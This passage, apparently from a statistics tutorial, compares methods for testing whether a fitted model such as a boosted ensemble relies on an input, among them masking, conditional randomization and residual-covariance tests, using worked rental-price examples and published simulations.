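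The intervals of Gan and colleagues describe the minipatch ensemble itself. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* notes that the quantity they estimate depends on the training data, the learner, the minipatch sizes and other tuning choices. With two columns per minipatch, for example, no learner can represent an interaction between three inputs. If 80% of the learners behind the full prediction were trained without the input under test, dropping the other 20% may change the prediction only slightly. An agency that sets rents with an ordinary boosted ensemble can't use these intervals to draw conclusions about that ensemble.

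### Testing many inputs

An analyst who tests every input needs to account for the number of tests. Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level α by that number, which limits the chance of even one false finding however the tests depend on each other. A less strict aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of M inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/M, and declares the inputs with the k smallest p-values significant. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.1. At α = 0.05, two inputs are significant under Bonferroni's correction and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

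P-values from the same test part can depend on each other so strongly that the false discovery rate becomes misleading. For each input j, the test with separate halves A and B compares the mean loss of the reduced model on B with the mean loss of the full model on A. If j is irrelevant, the reduced model predicts almost exactly like the full one, so the difference in mean loss is close to the full model's own loss on B minus its loss on A. That number is the same for every irrelevant input. If the flats in B happen to be harder to predict, all the irrelevant inputs look important at once.

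*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) reports simulations with 400 cases from a linear model in which one input in ten was relevant. The model fitted was a lasso, and the target was a false discovery rate of at most 20%. With 250 inputs, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to LOCO p-values gave an average false discovery rate of 14.6% and an average power of 16.2%. But individual runs tended to find either nothing or nearly everything, and neither result is useful to an analyst with one dataset. Declaring all 250 inputs significant in 16.2% of the runs and none in the rest would give the same averages, since 90% of the inputs were irrelevant and 90% of 16.2% is 14.6%.

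To fix this, Wen and colleagues draw new random halves for every input, which makes the scores of irrelevant inputs nearly independent. They also mask the input with a constant instead of retraining, and multiply each score by the model's loss with the input masked, which tends to be larger for relevant inputs. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Method | Power, 50 inputs | Power, 250 inputs | False discovery rate, 250 inputs |
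|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO with Benjamini–Hochberg | 46.7% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| LOCO, new halves for each input | 37.9% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Masking, new halves for each input | 100% | 49.1% | 19.8% |
| Masking, new halves and weighted scores | 100% | 65.5% | 19.3% |

Drawing new halves removes the all-or-nothing behaviour but doesn't give LOCO any power. The gain in power comes from masking, which also tests a different hypothesis. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6, so a model refitted without one input can partly replace it with the others, whereas a masked model isn't refitted and can't compensate. With the constant that Wen and colleagues used, masking a typical relevant input raises the best predictor's squared error about eight times as much as deleting it and refitting.

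Their selection rule needs no p-values. The scores of irrelevant inputs are about equally likely to be positive or negative, so for any threshold t, the number of scores below −t estimates how many irrelevant inputs score above t. The rule takes the smallest t for which this estimate, plus one, is at most 20% of the number of inputs above t. With 30 inputs above t and five below −t, the ratio is (5 + 1)/30, or 20%, so the rule can declare the 30 significant. Because of the added one, the rule must select at least five inputs at the 20% level, or 20 at the 5% level, if it selects any, so an agency with only three inputs can't use it.

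Wen and colleagues also tried the method with XGBoost on 600 cases with 100 inputs, 20 of them relevant, and a non-linear relation between inputs and outcome. Over 400 runs per setting, the false discovery rate stayed between 17.8% and 19.8%. Power was between 71% and 77% with normal noise and inputs, and between 46% and 61% with heavy-tailed ones. Stacking XGBoost with a lasso and a random forest raised power to between 78% and 81%, so a better predictor also gives the test more power.

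They tested their method with a lasso on real data on HIV mutations and resistance to seven drugs, using panels of known resistance mutations as the approximate truth. Over 100 reruns, it controlled false discoveries better than an earlier data-splitting method designed for linear models. The earlier method's false discoveries exceeded the 20% target for four of the drugs.

### Adding data until the result is clear

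If the agency gets a p-value of 0.08, it may want to collect another thousand flats and test again. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this kind of repeated testing, because someone who keeps adding data and testing at the 5% level will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis.

E-values let the analyst check the result after every new case and stop as soon as it is significant. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, like the payoff of a one-euro bet that is fair or worse. The analyst starts with one euro and stakes the whole total on each new case, so the payoffs multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1/20, so the analyst can reject at the 5% level as soon as it does.

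Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, study such bets on the inputs of fitted models. For each new case they draw a dummy value of the input from its distribution given the other inputs, query the model with it, and multiply the total by

1 + λ × (loss with the dummy value − loss with the real value).

If the input is conditionally independent of the outcome, the real and dummy values are interchangeable, so the expected factor is 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend on earlier cases but must be small enough that the factor can't be negative. With λ = 0.5 and a steady difference of 0.1, each case multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total reaches 20 after 62 cases.

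The guarantee is exact only if the analyst knows the distribution of the dummy values. Usually the analyst has to estimate it, which can raise the Type I error. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues bound the increase, apart from a small probability that their conditions fail, by

α × (exp(λ × Σ aₙbₙ) − 1),

where aₙ measures the error in the estimated distribution at step n and bₙ measures how much the fitted model still depends on the irrelevant input. If λ × Σ aₙbₙ is 0.1, a 5% test has a Type I error of at most 5.5%. The two errors multiply, so a model that has nearly learned to ignore the input makes a rough estimate of its distribution less harmful.

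They tried several versions of the bet on 1,555 HIV samples with 150 mutations, using a lasso, batches of 5, 10 or 20 cases, and 50 random seeds. For a mutation with no known effect on drug resistance, the average evidence never reached the threshold. For a mutation with a large effect, it reached the threshold in all versions. For a mutation whose effect is hard to detect, it did so in most versions of the same general type as the one above, but not in a version that converts the losses into probabilities. These results are averages over seeds and batch sizes, so they don't give an error rate. None of the models was a boosted ensemble.

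The agency could place the same kind of bet on its two retrained ensembles. If the loss difference D between them has an expected value of zero or less, 1 + λD has an expected value of at most 1. The agency could then keep adding test flats and stop as soon as the product of these factors reaches 20. Squared loss has no upper limit, so the agency would first have to cap the losses, and the conclusion would apply to the capped loss.

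## Can a fitted ensemble be tested without retraining it?

An analyst can test a fitted ensemble without retraining it by changing an input's values on the test cases and comparing the losses before and after the change. The meaning of the result depends on the replacement values. Using a fixed reference value tests the fitted model, while drawing values from the input's distribution given the other inputs tests conditional independence.

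### Masking with a reference value

AICO, short for "add-in covariates", is the masking test of Giesecke and colleagues. It measures an input's effect on a test case as the loss with the input masked minus the loss with its real value.

Suppose a flat lies 0.5 kilometres from the station and costs 900 euros, or 9.0 in the letting agency's units of hundreds of euros. The ensemble predicts 9.2 from the real distance and 8.1 when the agency enters the average distance of 2 kilometres instead. The squared losses are 0.04 and 0.81, so the effect is +0.77.

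For a continuous input, the reference value is normally its average in the training part. For a categorical input, it is the most common category other than the case's own, so a yes/no input always flips. The analyst can choose other reference values, as long as the choice doesn't use the test outcomes.

The null hypothesis is that the median effect is zero or less. Since AICO doesn't refit the ensemble, an input can be significant even if another column could replace it.

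Giesecke and colleagues also describe an unconditional version, which masks every input and then restores only the one under test. It can miss interactions. If the outcome depends on the product X₄ × X₅ and the reference value of X₅ is zero, restoring X₄ leaves the product at zero. In their simulations with such a product, neither input was ever significant under this version.

### A sign test with numbers

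AICO uses the sign test, which compares the number of positive effects with the number of heads in fair coin tosses. For 1,000 flats, the chance of 527 or more heads in 1,000 tosses is 4.7%, and the chance of 526 or more is 5.3%, so no cut-off gives exactly 5%. AICO rejects the null hypothesis if the count is 527 or more, and rejects it with probability 0.48 if the count is exactly 526. This makes the Type I error rate exactly 5% when the median is zero, and the rate is lower when the median is negative.

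Suppose masking distance raises the loss for 540 of the 1,000 flats. In 1,000 fair coin tosses, the chance of more than 540 heads is 0.0052 and the chance of at least 540 is 0.0062. The randomised p-value is a random number between these two, but Giesecke and colleagues recommend reporting both ends. The upper end is the ordinary p-value of a sign test. Both are below 0.05, so the agency rejects the null hypothesis without a random draw.

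The confidence interval for the median comes from sorting the effects. Its lower end is the 474th smallest effect with probability 0.52 and the 475th with probability 0.48, and it has no upper end. In the example, 460 effects are zero or negative, so both possible lower ends are positive. The interval therefore excludes zero, which agrees with the test.

For a given sample size, power depends only on the share of cases with a positive effect, not on how large the effects are. If masking worsens the prediction for 54% of all flats, 1,000 test flats give about 81% power. If it does so for 51%, the agency needs about 15,500 test flats for 80% power.

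### Simulations with a neural network

Giesecke and colleagues simulated a numerical outcome that depended on 12 of 19 inputs. They trained a neural network on a million cases and tested it on 500,000. In all ten runs, AICO found the 12 relevant inputs and none of the other seven, at both the 5% and the 1% level. It still found all 12 in every run with test sets of 500 cases. This was an easy problem, since the network explained more than 99% of the variance.

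Relevant inputs were harder to detect when the outcome was yes/no. With 1,000 test cases and a 5% significance level, AICO detected one relevant input in three of ten runs and a second in none.

The check of Type I error used only fitted networks in which the median effect of an irrelevant input was zero or less. Each network was tested on 10,000 new test sets. At the 5% level, the average rejection rate was at most 3.2% for any input in the numerical problem, and lower in the yes/no problem.

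AICO's main practical advantage is speed. It needs one set of predictions with the real inputs and one more set for each input tested. In the simulations, it ran more than a thousand times faster than the next fastest significance test, not counting the time to train the original network. It was also four to six times faster than permutation importance.

### The credit study

Giesecke and colleagues tested all 23 inputs of a boosted-tree model with 24 rounds of predictions and no further training. The model predicted whether credit card holders in Taiwan would default on a payment. Of the 30,000 cases, 60% were used for training, 15% for tuning and 25% (7,500 cases) for testing. The model averaged 100 XGBoost ensembles, each trained on a random resample of the training cases, and its area under the ROC curve on the test cases was 0.786.

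One of the three authors, Enguerrand Horel, works for the lender Upstart. The paper discloses that Upstart might use the methods commercially and that Horel might own its stock or options.

Nine inputs were significant at the 1% level. Six were the repayment statuses for the previous six months, with median effects that fell steadily from 0.150 for the latest month to 0.030 for the earliest. The others were marital status and sex, at about 0.002 each, and age, at 0.0004. Since the loss is cross-entropy, an effect of 0.150 means that masking the input lowers the probability the model assigns to the true outcome by 14%. For age the reduction is 0.04%, yet the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ after multiplying by 23 to correct for the number of inputs.

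The credit limit, education, six bill amounts and six payment amounts were not significant. When Giesecke and colleagues repeated the test on the 4,029 unmarried cardholders, the p-value for education was about 0.012, and they conclude that education helps predict default in this group. But education was one of 23 inputs tested in this subgroup, and multiplying its p-value by 23 to correct for multiple tests gives about 0.29.

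The results for the payment amounts are odd. For the latest payment, the median effect was −0.012 and the p-value was 1.000, so masking the payment improved the prediction for more than half of the cardholders. This may be because the reference value is the average, which a few very large payments usually pull above what most people pay. Replacing a typical payment with the average would then make the cardholder look safer, which lowers the loss if they don't default. The training also gave defaults extra weight, which tends to make predicted risks too high and such an improvement more likely.

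Masking has the opposite effect on the repayment statuses. A cardholder who paid in full is assigned the most common other category, which is some length of delinquency. This makes a safe cardholder look risky and raises the loss if the cardholder does not default. Part of the contrast between the two groups of inputs could therefore come from the reference values rather than from how much the ensemble uses each input.

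### A useful input with a negative median

An input can matter for every case and still have a negative median effect, as in the example of the agency's rental applicants. The ensemble has learned that applicants have a 90% probability of paying on time with a guarantor and 70% without. Masking flips the guarantor column. The table gives the effect on cross-entropy for each group, and each group's size if half or a fifth of all applicants have a guarantor.

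| Applicant | Effect of masking | Share if half have one | Share if a fifth have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, paid on time | +0.251 | 45% | 18% |
| Guarantor, paid late | −1.099 | 5% | 2% |
| No guarantor, paid on time | −0.251 | 35% | 56% |
| No guarantor, paid late | +1.099 | 15% | 24% |

If half of the applicants have a guarantor, masking hurts the prediction in 60% of cases and the median effect is +0.251. If a fifth have one, masking hurts the prediction in only 42% of cases and the median effect is −0.251. The average effect is slightly larger in the second case, at 0.146 compared with 0.135, but AICO will almost never reject the null hypothesis in that case, and it will reject less often the more applicants the agency tests.

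This happens because most applicants without a guarantor pay on time anyway. For them, the true value of the column makes the prediction worse, because it lowers the predicted probability of paying on time. The same can happen whenever one class is rare and most cases have the value that makes that class more likely, as is common in credit and medical data. The agency can avoid the problem by testing the mean effect with the z statistic from the basic test, but the Type I error is then no longer exact.

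### Ties in trees

AICO's theory assumes that the effects have a continuous distribution, so an effect of exactly zero has probability zero. Trees violate this assumption because a prediction changes only if masking moves the case across a threshold. For example, a single tree might use distance only among flats under 60 square metres, to separate those within 1 kilometre of the station from the rest. Of 1,000 test flats, 600 are larger than 60 square metres, and 200 of the small ones are more than 1 kilometre away. If masking sets distance to a reference value of 2 kilometres, it changes the predictions for only the remaining 200 flats. Even if masking worsens all 200 predictions, the other 800 effects are zero.

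Giesecke and colleagues count zeros as non-positive. They regard the zeros as rounding errors in effects that are really nonzero, which is reasonable for a neural network but not for a tree. Counting zeros this way never raises the Type I error rate above its nominal level, but here it makes the p-value for distance practically 1, and no amount of extra data would lower it.

They mention two alternatives, dropping the zeros or assigning them at random to the positive and negative counts. If masking worsens the predictions for 180 of the 200 affected flats and improves them for 20, dropping the zeros gives a p-value far below 0.001. The null hypothesis then becomes that, among the cases whose predictions change, masking is no more likely to worsen a prediction than to improve it. This seems the more useful hypothesis for a tree ensemble, provided the analyst also reports how many cases changed.

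Large ensembles have fewer ties because they have more thresholds, but they still have some. In the credit study, the median effect of the credit limit was exactly zero, with a p-value of about 0.80. The published p-value and confidence interval imply roughly 3,710 positive effects, 3,600 negative ones and 180 zeros. Without the zeros, the p-value would be about 0.10, which is much lower but still not significant.

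### Drawing replacement values at random

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, replace the fixed reference value with random draws. Their null hypothesis is conditional independence, so a rejection is evidence about the population as well as the model. The test has four steps:

1. Fit the model on the training part and compute its average loss t on the test part.
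2. For every test case, draw a dummy value of the input from its distribution given that case's other inputs. Compute the average loss with the dummy values.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K such losses.
4. Report p = (1 + the number of dummy losses that are t or less) / (K + 1).

If the agency draws 999 dummy columns and 12 of them give a loss as low as the real distances do, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

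The p-value is valid because the real and dummy values are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, as in the sequential test. The real column is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the K dummy columns, so the chance that it ranks in the best 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any model fixed before the analyst looks at the test part, even a very poor one, though the test may then have no power.

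If the ensemble ignores the input, all the losses are equal and the p-value is 1. This degenerate case isn't a problem because the test doesn't divide by a standard error.

The older conditional randomization test works the same way but allows any statistic, including ones that require refitting the model to each dummy dataset. Tansey and colleagues avoid refitting by using only the test loss of a fixed model. They also found a way to make fewer predictions. Since the average loss is a sum over cases, the analyst can compute each case's loss at, say, 50 possible values of the input and store the results for reuse. With 1,000 flats and 10,000 dummy columns, this takes 50,000 predictions instead of 10 million.

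Masking and resampling can produce opposite results for the same ensemble. Suppose the table lists floor area in both square feet and square metres, and the trees split on the square metres. The square feet determine the square metres exactly, so in the resampling test every dummy value equals the real one and the p-value is 1. Under AICO, which masks the column instead, the square metres would be highly significant.

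### Where the distribution comes from

Step 2 is the difficult one because nobody knows the distribution of an input given the others. Tansey and colleagues cite a result that conditional independence can't be tested without some assumption about the joint distribution. They assume that the analyst can estimate the input's conditional distribution reasonably well.

They tried this on 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, with 500 correlated inputs, 40 of them relevant, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. Shuffling each column as if it were independent of the others produced a rate of nearly 80%. Estimating the distribution with a neural network lowered the rate a lot, but not to 10%.

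Their correction fits 100 such networks to random resamples of the data, which gives a range of plausible probabilities for each dummy column. It takes weights from the upper part of the range for columns that count towards a larger p-value and from the lower part for the rest. This makes the p-value larger when the distribution is uncertain. With the correction, the false discovery rate was close to the target and there was little loss of power.

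The test generally found more of the relevant inputs when the model predicted better, but random forests were an exception. With 20 trees per forest, the test had low power in all the datasets. Tansey and colleagues suggest that most dummy values were close to the real ones and didn't cross a threshold, so the predictions stayed the same. Equal losses raise the p-value, which makes the test less likely to find the input relevant. Tansey and colleagues propose using more trees with more varied thresholds. A boosted ensemble with hundreds of trees should have less of this problem, but they didn't test one.

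Another remedy they suggest is the conditional permutation test, a variant that creates the dummy column by reordering the real values. It favours orders that fit the other inputs, whereas ordinary shuffling treats all orders as equally likely. Tansey and colleagues describe it as more robust to errors in the estimated distribution.

Giesecke and colleagues compared these tests with AICO and a retraining test in 1,000 runs of their numerical simulation, now with 10,000 training and 5,000 test cases. All four tests detected every relevant input in every run. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level for the irrelevant inputs, five of which were independent and two strongly correlated with each other.

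| Test | Independent inputs | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0.3–0.8% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Holdout randomization | 4.1–5.9% | 4.5–6.0% |
| Conditional permutation | 4.2–7.7% | 5.3–7.4% |
| LOCO, with retraining | 9.0–10.1% | 11.8–12.5% |

The holdout test should reject about 5% of the time, because its null hypothesis is true for these inputs. AICO tests a different null hypothesis, so its low rates don't mean that the holdout test is badly calibrated. An irrelevant input adds a little noise to a fitted network's predictions, and setting the input to its average removes most of that noise. Masking therefore tends to improve the predictions slightly, and the median effect falls below zero. Replacing the input with a random dummy value doesn't have this effect, because the new value adds noise too.

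For the correlated pair, masking one input while leaving the other unchanged creates combinations that are rare in the training data, where the network predicts unreliably. In a larger experiment with 2,000 runs, AICO rejected the null hypothesis for these two inputs 117 and 118 times, or about 6% of the time. Giesecke and colleagues then averaged the best three of five networks and replaced the masked input with a prediction from the other inputs instead of its overall average. This cut the rejections to 0 and 1. The prediction requires a regression for each input, though a simple linear one was enough here.

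### Shuffling only the unexplained part

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, studies a simpler way to generate dummy values. The analyst predicts the tested input from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors among the test cases, and adds them back to the predictions. If a flat's predicted distance is 2.0 kilometres and it receives another flat's error of −0.3, its dummy distance is 1.7 kilometres.

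Shuffling the errors gives the correct distribution only if they are independent of the other inputs. If distances vary more among large flats than among small ones, shuffling will give some small flats implausible distances.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the method doubly robust. For an irrelevant input, the average rise in loss approaches zero if either the model learns not to use the input or the dummy values follow the right distribution. As in the sequential test, the two errors multiply. If a linear model gives an irrelevant input a coefficient of 0.02 and the dummy values are off by 0.05 on average, the predictions shift by only 0.001. Retraining instead requires the errors of two separately fitted models to cancel.

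For linear models with normally distributed inputs, the bias provably shrinks like 1/n², compared with 1/n for LOCO. Ten times as much training data therefore reduces it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

Half of the general result, the proof that correct dummy values are sufficient, assumes a continuous model. As stated, it doesn't cover trees, whose predictions jump at each threshold. This may matter little in practice, because a continuous input almost never lies exactly on a threshold. The other half doesn't assume continuity, but it requires the ensemble's predictions to stop depending on irrelevant inputs as the data grow. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite theory that supports this for random forests, but a boosted ensemble that keeps splitting on noise wouldn't meet the requirement.

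Double robustness concerns the estimate and doesn't by itself produce a valid p-value. Degeneracy rules out a t-test here too, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the paired losses. If the dummy values come from the true distribution, each difference in loss is as likely to be positive as negative, and these tests are valid at any sample size.

With an estimated distribution, the Type I error is provably at most α plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The guarantee can be weak because the distance is calculated for the whole column of dummy values. Suppose the input is normal and the estimated mean is too high by 0.05 standard deviations for every flat. The distance is 0.02 for one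 flat but 0.57 for 1,000, so a 5% test is only guaranteed to have a Type I error of at most 62%. The actual error may be far lower, especially if the ensemble barely uses the input.

The Wilcoxon version found significant inputs in the breast cancer data, where the methods that widen the standard error found none. It also controlled the Type I error for an artificial irrelevant input added to the data.

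### Testing without holding data back

All the tests so far need cases that the ensemble hasn't seen. On its own training cases, overfitting would make the real values beat dummy values even if the input were irrelevant. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, get around this by never using the real value in the comparison. They compare two dummy values:

1. Predict the input from the other inputs, and separately from the other inputs and the outcome.
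2. Create one dummy value from each prediction by adding a shuffled prediction error.
3. Compute the ensemble's loss with each dummy value, for every case.
4. Compare the paired losses with a Wilcoxon or sign test.

If the input is irrelevant, the outcome doesn't help predict it, so both dummy values have the same distribution and neither tends to give a lower loss, even on the training cases. If the input is relevant, the dummy value generated using the outcome should be closer to the real one and give a lower loss. The analyst can therefore train and test the ensemble on the same full dataset, which matters most when the dataset is small, such as the 300 cases in the gradient boosting benchmark.

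The exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows both predictions' true averages. In practice, the analyst estimates them by regression, and including the outcome changes the fit slightly even when the input is irrelevant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the resulting gap between the two distributions of losses shrinks like 1/√n. This is not quite fast enough, because the chance variation in a test on n cases shrinks at the same rate. The proof also requires a model whose predictions change gradually, which excludes trees. Where the proof falls short, they rely on a conjecture that the error becomes negligible because the ensemble also learns to ignore the input. Their simulations with forests and boosting support this conjecture.

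The method can also miss relevant inputs. Suppose rents are high for very old and very new buildings and low for those in between. A high rent is then little help in telling whether a building is old or new, so adding the rent may not change the predicted year of construction. The two dummy values would have nearly the same distribution, and the test would have almost no power, even though the year matters a great deal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that simple regressions may miss such richer relationships.

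### A foundation model as the source of dummy values

*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses one TabPFN model to predict the outcome and another to generate the dummy values. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model that needs no training run for each dataset because it takes the training cases as part of its input. The test compares the average log probability of the real outcomes under the real column with the same average under each of 1,000 dummy columns. The p-value has the same form as in the holdout test.

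Salem tested each input in 11 types of simulated data, with five runs per type. The published rates imply about eight false rejections in 280 tests of irrelevant inputs at the 5% level, or 3%. The highest rate was 10%, in data with two strongly correlated inputs, but that is only two rejections in 20 tests.

Power was 100% for eight types of data, 60% and 40% for two non-linear types, and zero for the last type. In the last type, the outcome depended on the sine of X₁, and X₂ was a near-copy of X₁ (correlation about 0.995), which left very little for X₁ to add. Yet the test always detected X₁ in another type of data where the copy was equally close but the relation was linear. Each result is based on only five tests, too few to show how reliably the method separates near-copies.

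These p-values concern the population and the predictions of TabPFN, so they don't show whether the agency's boosted ensemble uses an input. But the agency could generate the dummy distances with TabPFN and compute the losses with its own ensemble. This would be a holdout randomization test of that ensemble, and the test's validity would depend on how well TabPFN reproduces the distribution of distances given the other inputs.

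## Do other kinds of test find more of the relevant inputs?

Other kinds of test sometimes find more of the relevant inputs. Tests that correlate residuals can detect an input with about a third of the test cases that LOCO needs, if the outcome mostly rises or mostly falls with the input. Another group of tests uses the way the algorithm builds its trees to calculate the chance variation in an ensemble's predictions, but these tests work only for modified forests and modified boosting.

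### Correlating the residuals

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that doesn't compare losses at all. To test the distance to the station, the letting agency takes four steps:

1. Predict each flat's distance from the other inputs, and subtract the prediction from the real distance.
2. Predict each flat's rent from the other inputs, and subtract the prediction from the real rent.
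3. Multiply the two residuals, Rᵢ = (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ) × (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ).
4. Divide the mean product R̄ by its standard error. With s for the standard deviation of the m products, this gives z = R̄ / (s/√m).

Suppose a flat is 0.5 kilometres from the station and its rent is 9.0 (in hundreds of euros), while the predictions from its other inputs are 2.0 and 8.4. The residuals are −1.5 and 0.6, and their product is −0.9. If flats near the station tend to cost more than predicted, most products are negative. With 1,000 flats, a mean product of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.6 give z = −2.6. The test is two-sided because the relation could go in either direction, so the p-value is 0.008.

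The analyst can use any regression method. With boosted ensembles, the analyst should fit both models on the training part and compute the residuals on the test part, because an overfitted ensemble's training residuals are too small.

This test needs none of the repairs for degeneracy. The residual products still vary when an input is irrelevant, because neither the distance nor the rent is fully predictable. The exception is an input that the other inputs determine exactly, such as the second floor-area column, for which z is undefined (0/0).

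The test does need reasonably accurate regressions. Let ξ and e be the true residuals of distance and rent, and let a and b be the errors of the two fitted models. The product for one flat is then

(ξ + a)(e + b) = ξe + ξb + ae + ab.

If distance is irrelevant, the first three terms average out on test data, but ab may not. Shah and Peters therefore require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 test flats and true residuals with variance 1, the standard error is 0.01. If both mean squared errors are 0.01, the bias can be as large as one standard error. If they are 0.02 and 0.001, the bias is at most 0.45 standard errors, so a good model of distance can make up for a poor model of rent. LOCO instead requires the errors of its two models to cancel.

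Every test needs some requirement of this kind when the other inputs are continuous. Shah and Peters prove that, in this case, a test of conditional independence whose Type I error is at most 5% for every possible distribution has at most 5% power against every alternative, whatever the sample size. If the other inputs take only a few values, the analyst can avoid the problem by running an ordinary independence test within each group of observations that share the same values.

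Residuals can be related in ways other than correlation, but a test for any kind of dependence between them would often reject a true null hypothesis, even with perfect regressions. If distances and rents both vary more among large flats, for example, large distance residuals will tend to accompany large rent residuals even if distance is irrelevant. Shah and Peters use a similar example to show the problem.

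If the average rent doesn't depend on distance once the other inputs are known, the expected product is zero. A rejection is therefore evidence against conditional mean independence, and so against risk invariance under squared loss. It doesn't show whether the agency's own ensemble uses distance, because the test never fits a model of rent that includes distance.

### Effects that cancel out

The covariance can be zero even when the input matters. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025) gives the example Y = X² + noise, where X is symmetric around zero. Suppose X is −1 for old buildings, 0 for those in between and 1 for new ones, with all three equally common and X independent of the other inputs. The average of Y is 2/3, so apart from noise the residuals of Y are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by X gives −1/3, 0 and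 1/3, which average zero, so more data won't help the test. LOCO can detect that X matters because deleting X raises the squared error by 2/9.

The effects of an interaction can cancel in the same way. If Y is the product of two independent inputs that are symmetric around zero, raising one increases Y half the time and decreases it the other half.

*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg and colleagues, 2022) solves this by learning which function of the input to use. On one half of the data, the analyst estimates h, the change in the best prediction of Y when the input becomes available. On the other half, the analyst predicts h and Y from the other inputs and multiplies the residuals as before. In the example, h is X² − 2/3, and the products are 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Their average is 2/9, which equals the rise in squared error that LOCO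 measures. The regressions can use any flexible method, including random forests.

The projected measure also removes LOCO's bias under the null hypothesis. In the earlier example without inputs, LOCO's loss difference is 2aY − a², where a is the training mean, and the −a² term makes the test reject too rarely. The projected measure uses the product aY instead. Dividing by the standard error cancels a except for its sign, so z is approximately standard normal and the test rejects 5% of the time.

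With real inputs, the analyst also has to predict h from the other inputs. If the tested input is irrelevant, h is small and mostly noise from a fitted model, so the prediction error has to be small compared with h. Tree ensembles may not be accurate enough for this.

Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*, detect such effects without learning h. They predict Y from the other inputs, take the residuals e, and estimate

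−E(e × e′ × distance between W and W′),

where W contains all the inputs, including the one under test, and the prime marks a second, independent case. If flats with similar inputs tend to have residuals of the same sign, this quantity is positive. It is zero only under conditional mean independence. In the example with three building ages, it is 4/81 if X is the only input.

Their test uses the whole dataset without splitting it and needs only one regression. But that regression is a linear combination of fixed curves, not an ensemble. The theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, which is false if rents vary more among old buildings than among new ones.

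### Why residual tests need fewer cases

In a linear model, residual tests have an advantage over LOCO that follows from a short calculation. Let X̃ be the part of the input that the others can't predict, and β its coefficient. The best predictor with the input makes the error e, which is pure noise with variance σ². The best predictor without it makes the error d + e, where d = βX̃. For one test case,

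LOCO: (d + e)² − e² = d² + 2de,

covariance measure: X̃ × (d + e) = (d² + de) / β.

Dividing by β has no effect on the size of z, because it changes the mean and the standard error by the same factor. Apart from this, both quantities have the mean E(d²), but the noise term de is twice as large in LOCO and so adds four times as much variance. The relative efficiency of the covariance measure is therefore

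[Var(d²) + 4σ²E(d²)] / [Var(d²) + σ²E(d²)].

Zheng and Raskutti give this result, in slightly different notation, in a paper that *Statistica Sinica* has accepted. The ratio is always above 1. It approaches 4 when the noise dominates, because Var(d²) then hardly matters, and 1 when the noise vanishes.

If X̃ is normally distributed, Var(d²) is 2v², where v = E(d²) is the LOCO score, and the ratio becomes (4σ² + 2v) / (σ² + 2v). The next table applies this formula to the earlier example of two correlated inputs, with β = 1 and σ² = 1. Its last two columns give the approximate number of test cases needed for 80% power at the 5% level if the fitted models are the best possible.

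| Correlation ρ | LOCO of X₁ | Relative efficiency | Cases, LOCO | Cases, covariance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 45 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 140 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 1,250 | 410 |

The covariance measure reduces the amount of data needed by less than the relative efficiency implies, because it needs a two-sided test and LOCO needs only a one-sided test. However, the formula for LOCO doesn't include any of the repairs for degeneracy. One such repair, using separate test cases for the two models, would require far more data.

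The covariance measure also needs fewer observations when the outcome is binary. In the example of rental applicants, half of whom have a guarantor, the LOCO test with cross-entropy needed about 350 applicants for 80% power. For the covariance measure, the guarantor column's residual is 0.5 or −0.5, and the outcome's residual is 0.2 for an applicant who pays on time and −0.8 for one who doesn't. The products of the two residuals have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so about 120 applicants are enough for the same power.

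Zheng and Raskutti extend the comparison to non-linear effects that add up without interacting. When the noise dominates, their condition simplifies, and the efficiency of the covariance measure relative to LOCO is 4r², where r is the correlation between X̃ and the part of the input's effect that the other inputs can't predict. The covariance measure is therefore more efficient if r is above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the effect X³ of an independent, normally distributed input, r² is 0.6 and the relative efficiency is 2.4. For X², both are zero.

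The projected measure can have the advantage for effects of any shape. If the analyst has learned h perfectly, h equals d and the product is d² + de, whether or not the relation is linear. In practice, errors in h reduce power, and a weak effect is hard to learn from half of the data.

### Simulations with boosted trees

Zheng and Raskutti also tested these predictions on boosted trees. They simulated 1,000 cases with 20 inputs, eight of which affected the outcome, and repeated each simulation 100 times.

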